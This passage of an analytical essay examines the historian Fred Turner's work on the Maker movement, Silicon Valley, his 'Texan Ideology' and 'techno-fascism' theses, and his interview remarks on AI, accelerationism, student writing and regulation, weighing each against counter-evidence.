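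*L'Usage de l'art*, a book published in French, brings the Burning Man and Facebook studies together.

### The Puritan roots of the Maker movement

The third of these studies covers promoters of the Maker movement, who had something to sell to the general public. The movement was a wave of enthusiasm for 3D printers, laser cutters and shared workshops, which its promoters said would let ordinary people reinvent manufacturing. In 2014 President Obama held a Maker Faire at the White House and spoke of a revolution in American industry.

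Turner (2018), in *Millenarian Tinkering*, examines the writings of six leading promoters of the Maker movement and finds that they follow the plot of a Puritan tract. "Millenarian" describes the belief that a new age of salvation is coming. In the Puritan version, a lonely soul in a barren landscape searches itself for signs of God's grace, finds them, and joins the saved. In the Maker version, the landscape is the American economy after the recession of 2007 to 2009, which destroyed more than 7.5 million jobs, and creativity replaces grace.

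Turner's first case is *Fab* (2005), by the MIT physicist Neil Gershenfeld. In 1998 Gershenfeld offered a class on how to make almost anything. He planned for ten students, but about a hundred turned up, wanting to build things for their own pleasure, including a device that could record a scream and replay it later. The class led to a series of "fab labs", small workshops with about $20,000 of equipment each, in places including inner-city Boston, India and Ghana. Gershenfeld wrote that the universe is literally a computer and suggested that people with the right tools might learn to program matter and even life, though he could have told this as a business story. Turner finds a missionary tone in the passages about the overseas labs, which show formerly colonised people gratefully receiving advanced tools and discovering their inner gifts.

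The resemblance is real, but it doesn't prove descent from the Puritans. Turner concedes that the promoters may not be religious and may know nothing of the history. Self-help books and advertisements are also full of lost people who discover a hidden gift. In a footnote, Turner mentions a much closer relative, the prosperity gospel, a modern Protestant teaching that God rewards the faithful with wealth. His economic point doesn't depend on a Puritan origin: if a laid-off worker's salvation depends on inner creativity, a worker who stays poor has only himself to blame.

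### Seeing Silicon Valley

*Seeing Silicon Valley: Life Inside a Fraying America* (2021) is about the people who live among Silicon Valley's technology companies. Turner made it with the photographer Mary Beth Meehan, whose portraits appear with short accounts of her subjects' lives. Many of them work hard but still struggle to afford a home in one of the richest places on earth.

The book partly corrects Turner's habit of writing about people with magazines, consultancies and famous friends. He had followed such people for two decades because they leave records and spread ideas, which cooks and security guards rarely do. The portraits show what the firms leave out when they talk about community, though readers need wage and housing figures to know how common a hardship is.

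Turner also received the Eugene S. Ferguson Prize from the Society for the History of Technology in 2021. Stanford again doesn't name the winning work. The year fits *Seeing Silicon Valley*, but that isn't enough to show that the prize was for that book.

### The Texan Ideology

In "The Texan Ideology", an essay for The Baffler, Turner proposed a successor to the Californian Ideology. The political theorist Richard Barbrook and the artist Andy Cameron had given that name to the technology industry's mix of hippie individualism and free-market belief thirty years earlier, in "The Californian Ideology", published in the British journal Mute in 1995.

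The essay begins at Tesla's Gigafactory outside Austin, which opened in 2022 on a 2,500-acre site. In the passage that appears in RealClearBooks' *The Texan Ideology* (2026), Turner calls the factory "a walled fortress as big as a cattle ranch". He thinks Elon Musk and his political backers use it to tell entrepreneurs that men with enough willpower will build the future in the Bible Belt, as oilmen did a century ago.

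Daily's *I have said that Texas is a state of mind*, a blog post from November 2025, quotes Turner at length on how the technology industry has changed. Turner says that the hippies have aged out of the industry and the yuppies have retired. In the 1990s companies were building a global network, and a loose spirituality about human connection suited that work. Now that the network exists, the money comes from collecting the data people generate and selling the patterns in it. Turner calls this extraction, and he thinks Texas is an ideal home for it because the state grew rich on cattle, slave-picked cotton and oil and has long mixed business with conservative Christianity. Watters's *Reflecting Pools* quotes another passage, in which Turner describes the result as a blend of "neoliberal economic policies and Christian-nationalist cultural ambition". Watters, who writes about education technology,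 worries about its effect on schools, since Texas already influences textbooks across the country.

Three men carry much of the argument:

- Musk doesn't go to church but calls himself a "cultural Christian" and praises the teachings of Jesus.
- Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, is Jewish and promotes "Judeo-Christian" values. He moved his think tank, the Cicero Institute, from California to Texas and helped to establish the University of Austin, which teaches the great books of the Western canon.
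- Tim Dunn is an oil billionaire whom Turner calls the state's most powerful figure.

Turner says all three want to blend church, state and market in ways that help the people best placed to turn public resources into private profit. He adds that this kind of Christianity leads to "private compounds, not soup kitchens".

The cases don't fit the thesis very well. Dunn matches it best, and he comes from the oil business. Musk's religion sounds more like a cultural preference than a faith, and Lonsdale had founded his think tank before he left California. Extraction didn't depend on Texas either, since Google and Facebook built the business of harvesting personal data in California, as Turner's own article on Facebook describes. Texas also has cheap land and no state income tax, which would attract billionaires whatever their religion.

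Writers also disagree about how much has changed. Sylvie Laurent, writing in the French journal Contretemps, objects to accounts that treat the industry's turn to the right as a break with its founding ideals, because they perpetuate the legend that those ideals were progressive. Her objection applies less to Turner than to most, since he told Sun that the hope of replacing politics with business and technology runs from cybernetics through the counterculture to the present. But one of his examples supports Laurent's argument. He says that the Texan Ideology is returning to California, and cites a 2025 essay in the Stanford Review that praised the Texas oil boom and called for the conquest of Greenland and Mars. Peter Thiel, later a prominent investor, co-founded that conservative paper as a Stanford undergraduate in the 1980s, so its politics need not have come from Texas.

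Turner traces the authoritarian fusion of free markets and evangelical Christianity in Texas through two centuries of ranching and oil, a history that is also open to question. The political scientist Clyde Barrow, whose argument KPFA's *Texas* summarises, also sees this fusion, but he says the state's Republican Party was previously corporate libertarian. That makes the fusion look like the party's recent work. In an interview with The Nation (2026), David Griscom recalls the cowboy strike, in which ranch hands organised against the cattle barons, so the cowboy could have become a symbol of organised labour.

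The essay is more convincing about which stories technology leaders now find useful than about why they moved. Turner has doubts too, and ends by suggesting that the two ideologies may have more in common than they seem to, and that poor schools and expensive housing might lead Texans to vote their leaders out. *Fred Turner on Countercultures, Cybercultures, and Californian and Texan Ideologies*, a New Books Network podcast recorded in April 2025, before the essay appeared, describes the migration as "perhaps only brief".

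### "Techno-fascism"

A few months before the essay, Turner told Sun that he was a fan of a harsher term, "techno-fascism", though he granted that many people find it too extreme.

Turner begins his case with the enormous sums that companies learned to earn, from about 2006, by watching what people did online. Their leaders began to treat the profits as proof that they were doing good. When Turner visited Google in those years, he asked employees what "good" meant. They said it meant providing people with information, which was what Google did. By that reasoning, regulators were obstructing work that improved the world.

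Zuckerberg holds special shares that let him win any vote at Facebook, and Turner calls the company "a dictatorship, straight up". Democratic government looks slow and wasteful to someone running such a firm, though Sun remarked that the companies waste money too. Turner believes that Musk, Thiel, Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Sundar Pichai of Google imagine a society run the way their firms are. He compares their promise of efficiency to Mussolini's promise to make the trains run on time, and points out that a cotton plantation could also look efficient to anyone who didn't have to work in the field.

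Sun asked Turner why he thought of politics as dividing up resources when companies could create more of everything. Turner said he favored abundance, but that people at the top would try to take it and build power around it. That is a fair answer, and it explains why he doesn't think a well-run company is a model for a country, since customers and shareholders can be satisfied while warehouse workers have no say.

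The list of names is less precise. Amazon and Tesla have long had a single class of ordinary shares, so Bezos and Musk don't get their power from shares with extra votes, as Zuckerberg does. Pichai is a hired chief executive at a company whose founders hold the controlling votes.

The word "fascism" goes further than Turner's evidence supports. Historical fascism had a mass party, street violence and a cult of the nation, and it expected business to serve the state. A founder who can't lose a shareholder vote has none of these, and his employees can resign. The historian Quinn Slobodian's description fits Turner's facts better. In Chicago Booth's *How 'Muskism' Is Changing American Capitalism*, he argues that technology billionaires want to make the state their dependent client, so that private companies take over public functions without democratic constraints. That would be dangerous, but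 it reverses the fascist relationship between business and the state. Turner comes closer to justifying the word later in the interview, when he talks about masked troops seizing people on American streets. But those troops answered to a government, and he would need to show what the founders had to do with them.

Many readers now accept the comparison. In *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'*, a conversation with the writer, Hendrix (2026) introduces Durán's book *The Nerd Reich: Silicon Valley Fascism and the War on Democracy* as a New York Times bestseller.

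### City of Desire

In *City of Desire*, a book in progress, Turner shifts his focus from California to the New York art world from about 1975 to 1993, the year *Wired* began. His teaching has also moved toward these subjects. Stanford lists a 2023–24 course on media, art and politics in the 1980s, and another for spring 2026 on technology, art and innovation in New York. As of August 2026, the university's list of his published books did not include *City of Desire*.

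## How did a historian of the counterculture come to speak about AI, and what does he say?

Turner talks about AI because many of his students and colleagues at Stanford build it, and because interviewers who ask him about the counterculture also ask about chatbots. He has not written a book on AI, and most of his opinions about it come from these interviews, in which he thinks aloud and is not always consistent.

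### Engineers in the classroom

For about twenty years Turner has taught an undergraduate course called The Rise of Digital Culture. He told Sun in July 2025 that about 30 per cent of its students major in computer science. The course runs from the democratic hopes of the first cyberneticists to Mark Zuckerberg's control of Facebook. Turner wants the future engineers in the class to see that well-meaning people made the decisions in between, and that they will be "social actors" themselves.

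The 30 per cent figure probably describes students from a few years ago. Turner said he taught the course every year, but Stanford's most recent listing for it is autumn 2023, and running the department has reduced his teaching. The syllabus, as he described it, also does not extend to AI.

His second connection is Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which the university founded in 2019 to "improve the human condition", according to the Hoover Institution. Turner told Sun that his mission there is to expand the definition of "human" beyond "user". People in technology talk about humans all the time, he said, but they almost always mean users. Software also affects many people who never use it. A warehouse worker's shift may be set by a program that only the manager opens, and a designer who thinks only about users will overlook the worker. Turner gave no example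 of how he had changed the institute's work, though, and his university profile lists him as an affiliate, with no part in running it.

He also has readers close to the industry. Sun's book club read *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, though one club doesn't show how widely engineers read him. She had spent much of 2025 talking to people who work on AI, and those who expect machines to match human intelligence often told her that a body is just a system of information, so a machine given the same information would be as intelligent as a person. They thought cameras and sensors could capture even a cook's unspoken skill. Turner's book helps to explain this view, which is very close to the cybernetic picture of the person that the New Communalists took up.

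Knowing where an idea came from doesn't show whether it is true. Turner replied to Sun that such thinking ignores the body. He said he was 64 and could not download his consciousness fast enough to stop arthritis. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to escape old age by becoming software, but it doesn't address the people Sun had described, whose claim was about whether a machine could think.

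### "An extension of search"

In that July 2025 interview, Turner told Sun that AI was "a whole lot less important than people think it is", and that he would hold this view until it became a lot more effective. He called it an extension of search, with some social media mixed in. Sun had expected him to be alarmed by AI, since it lets people talk for hours without meeting another human being. But Turner wasn't especially worried about people who talk too much to chatbots, because people can talk to their dolls too.

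Turner spoke partly from experience. He used AI regularly, mostly to have his own work read back to him in what he called the "middle mind", the way *Time* magazine might put it for a thirteen-year-old. He found that very useful, but he would not trust a model to interpret a text from the past.

AI was already becoming more effective. In the same month, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by solving five of its six problems. The problems were new and each needed a written proof, so a search engine could not have looked up the answers. The phrase "an extension of search" doesn't describe such a system. In mathematics at least, AI was starting to meet the condition Turner had set for changing his mind.

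AI's importance is harder to judge than its effectiveness. A gold medal in mathematics doesn't make housing more affordable, and a marking scheme can't settle how to read a Puritan sermon, so Turner's doubts about AI in historical work could still hold. But few people at his university would now call AI a minor technology. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in January, compared it to electricity and the internet, while warning that even the most advanced models still fail in unpredictable ways.

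Turner also had a historical reason for calm. In the early 1960s people were terrified that automation would leave whole generations without work, but "people found things to do". In the 1990s enthusiasts said that online communities would make factories unnecessary, and that didn't happen either.

The 1960s comparison is a useful warning against panic, though it offers little insight into what happens to the particular people who lose their jobs. Whether it holds also depends on how capable AI becomes. People found things to do after the 1960s because there was still plenty of work that machines couldn't do, and AI may leave less.

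The comparison with the 1990s weakens Turner's argument. The utopian predictions of that decade failed, as his own books explain, but the internet still became enormously important. If AI follows the same course, it will matter, as its promoters claim, even though they are wrong about what it does for society.

### Who puts AI at the centre?

Turner thinks people talk about AI so much partly because its makers want them to. He borrows the idea of a "computerization movement" from Rob Kling and Suzanne Iacono, two scholars of technology who wrote about it in the 1990s. Such a movement forms around a new computer technology to assert its importance. Turner stressed to Sun that its members can include critics. People who warn that AI will destroy the world and people who sell it both tell the public that AI is the thing to discuss. Turner would rather discuss military and economic policy, the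 distribution of resources and the future of democracy.

In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told an audience at Stanford's business school that AI was a "species-level transition" and that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity" (The Stanford Daily, *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"*, 2026). The historian Jill Lepore, though a critic of the industry, also puts AI near the centre of political life in her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*. Kane's Scientific American article *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction* reports her view that the fight over data centres may be where the machine stops.

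If a movement includes its own critics, it is hard for anyone to stay out of it. Turner himself joins it whenever he answers a question about AI. The idea of such a movement describes how attention gathers around a technology, but it can't show whether the technology deserves that attention, because a movement would also form around an important technology.

Turner said that the people he saw pushing AI into the centre of discussion worked "in AI and cognate industries", while shoe manufacturers were screaming about tariffs and Chinese labour. He added that makers of new devices attach them to stories that powerful institutions already believe. A senator who knows nothing about language models has heard for decades that America must defend itself against communism, so a company that promises to help beat China will get a hearing, and perhaps money. Sun suspected that the AI companies also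 used this story to avoid regulation, since polls showed that the public disliked AI.

The argument about China is persuasive, but the claim about who was talking about AI was too narrow even in 2025, when institutions that don't make money by selling AI were also discussing it. In May, two months before the interview, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals who had just elected him that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. In December, the Bank of England warned that debt-financed spending on AI could add to the risks to financial stability.

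The Pope and the Bank could both still be reacting to a conversation that the companies started. Their concerns also fit Turner's outlook. The Pope spoke of justice and labour, which are close to Turner's priorities. The Bank was worried about debt, and the lenders would be in more trouble if AI turned out to be as overrated as Turner thought in 2025.

### In a hurry to leave the body

Sun also asked Turner where accelerationism began. This is the view that people should speed up technological change to reach a better or radically different future, and it had come back into fashion online as "e/acc". Turner doubted that it had a single origin. He told her it was a mindset that returns whenever a revolutionary technology appears. The steam engine, the cotton gin and the electric light each seemed to open up a new way of living, and the people closest to the machines wanted to reach it faster.

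They have disagreed about where "there" is. Turner mentioned Kevin Kelly, the former *Wired* editor, who is a born-again Christian and thinks technology is heading towards God. Others expect a singularity, when machine intelligence exceeds human control or understanding. Still others simply expect a better society. Some are on the left, such as Nick Srnicek, who has argued that left-wing movements should give up their taste for small gatherings and develop advanced technology. Turner thinks they all mistakenly believe that history has a destination.

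His moral objection is about the body. He said that people who love their embodied selves want to be where they are and are not "straining to accelerate a departure". He called accelerationism nihilistic "all the way down" and traced a line from the Italian Futurists, who worshipped speed and trains and then war, to Mussolini.

The Futurists fit his general claim, but it is wrong about many people. A patient with an incurable disease may want faster research precisely because she wants to keep her body. People who hope AI will speed up drug discovery want speed for similar reasons.

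Turner is more convincing when he talks about money. He observed that accelerationism is "a profitable discourse" for people who develop and sell technology, because their customers and investors pay them to speed it up. In September 2026, however, the leaders of three of the biggest AI companies "seemed to agree" that it was time to moderate the pace of development, according to the legal scholar Palfrey (2026) in his blog post *Holding up more voices in this big week*. Turner's point would not lead one to expect this. Palfrey welcomed the apparent agreement but said he took it with "a very big grain of salt" because of the companies' past behavior.

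Hassabis also doesn't fit Turner's argument well. He talks about the singularity, so he seems to believe history is heading somewhere, but in the same talk he asked for more international coordination on regulation. People can believe in a destination without trying to reach it as fast as possible. The firms' leaders may also have wanted a slower race for commercial reasons, such as an existing lead, and we can't tell from their public statements which motive counted for more.

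### Learning to write

Turner's more practical worry is that language models will stop his students learning to write. At first he tried to ban them. A student told him he sounded just like the professors who used to complain about Wikipedia, and he had to admit the student was right. He told Sun in 2025 that AI was about as good as Wikipedia, or "about 70% good", and that teachers had to find a way to work with it. He planned to begin his large introductory course, Media, Culture, and Society, with an hour's discussion of how the class should use the models. Stanford lists the course for winter 2026.

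He was worried partly because the models write badly. They made him sound like an eighth-grader and gave all his sentences three clauses. He compared this to dating apps, which get people to squeeze themselves into a standard profile so that strangers can recognise them. He was also worried because students work out what they think by writing and rewriting, and a student who hands that work to a machine will leave without the skill. Sun agreed. She said that software engineers usually start with a specification, but when she writes an essay, she often discovers halfway through that her argument makes no sense, whereas a model would have bent the facts to fit the argument.

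Turner hoped that students who could see the difference in quality might choose to write for themselves, but the complaint about bad prose will matter less as the models improve. Better models strengthen the complaint about practice, because a student has little reason to struggle through a fourth draft if the machine's first one is better, even though the struggle is how she would have found the flaw in her argument.

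### Seat belts

Later in 2025 Turner took AI somewhat more seriously. In CAPTivated's *The Personalized Public Sphere with Fred Turner*, a podcast episode from Purdue University, he said that AI could be very good at developing drugs, solving certain computational problems and writing certain kinds of code. These uses go well beyond an extension of search. The series launched only in February 2026, according to CAPTivated's *What's wrong with our media?*, but the episode was recorded in the autumn of 2025, since Turner says in it that "The Texan Ideology" had come out about a week earlier.

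Turner still called general intelligence "a fantasy". He objected that nobody says what it is. In the 1990s, people similarly said that the internet had to connect everyone, without explaining what connection meant. He thinks the vagueness is deliberate in both cases, since a company can use an undefined goal to justify anything. He wants institutions to start with their own purposes and use AI where someone has shown that it works. He had just come back from a conference in France where about two thousand people, mostly civic leaders, were trying to do that.

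This is sensible advice for a hospital or a town council, but it fits the technology less well than it used to, because companies now sell general-purpose models that can both write a letter and help with a proof. A hospital that buys one for its paperwork also gets its other capabilities.

Turner also wanted governments to regulate AI companies as they had regulated oil. He had already compared these companies to extractive industries in the late summer of 2023, when he told 黄, 崔 and 蔡 in *个人计算机与反文化篇(二)*, a Chinese interview about personal computers and the counterculture, that Facebook and the AI companies were essentially mining people's interactions and reselling them. He ended that interview by saying that the answer was "in politics, not in technology". His favourite example on CAPTivated was the seat belt, which car companies were very reluctant to fit until legislators made them,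 and which saved a lot of lives. Turner said that when technology firms demand that the state get out of the way, "their fear is a measure of our power".

Hanna Sistek, one of the podcast's hosts, pointed out that companies and countries are racing to build general intelligence first, and none of them wants to stop alone. Turner replied that the discussion should not centre on general intelligence, which doesn't answer her point. The seat belt law worked because a government could impose it on every car sold in the country, whoever made it. A government can do the same for AI products sold at home, but it can't stop a laboratory abroad from building a more powerful system.

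Turner's case for regulation doesn't depend on how intelligent AI is, and neither do several of his other arguments. Sellers profit from haste whether their product is brilliant or mediocre. If AI creates a great deal of wealth, deciding how to distribute it becomes more urgent. But his claim to Sun that AI was distracting good people from democracy, military policy and the distribution of resources makes sense only if AI has little effect on those things. Turner had a counterexample in the work of his former student Daniel Akselrad, who had studied digital battlefield displays that sped up decisions so much that a soldier could fire before he had fully thought about it.

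No public comment by Turner on AI from 2026 has been found, so he may have changed his mind since his earlier remarks. On 12 November 2026 he introduced Paulina Borsook, a former *Wired* writer, at a Stanford event about *Cyberselfish*, her 2000 attack on the tech industry's libertarianism. Iyer's (2026) report for the student newspaper, *'Real 2008 vibes'*, quotes him only on the 1990s. He said that most journalists then were writing about an empty "electronic frontier", and that Borsook's book "opened the door to the critical study of the tech world". Borsook did discuss AI, and said that the way its companies were investing heavily in one another reminded her of 2008. A recent graduate involved in a campus AI group complained to Iyer that a student could finish a degree without ever touching on the effects of technology on society. Turner's course on that subject doesn't appear in Stanford's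 listings for either of the two previous academic years.
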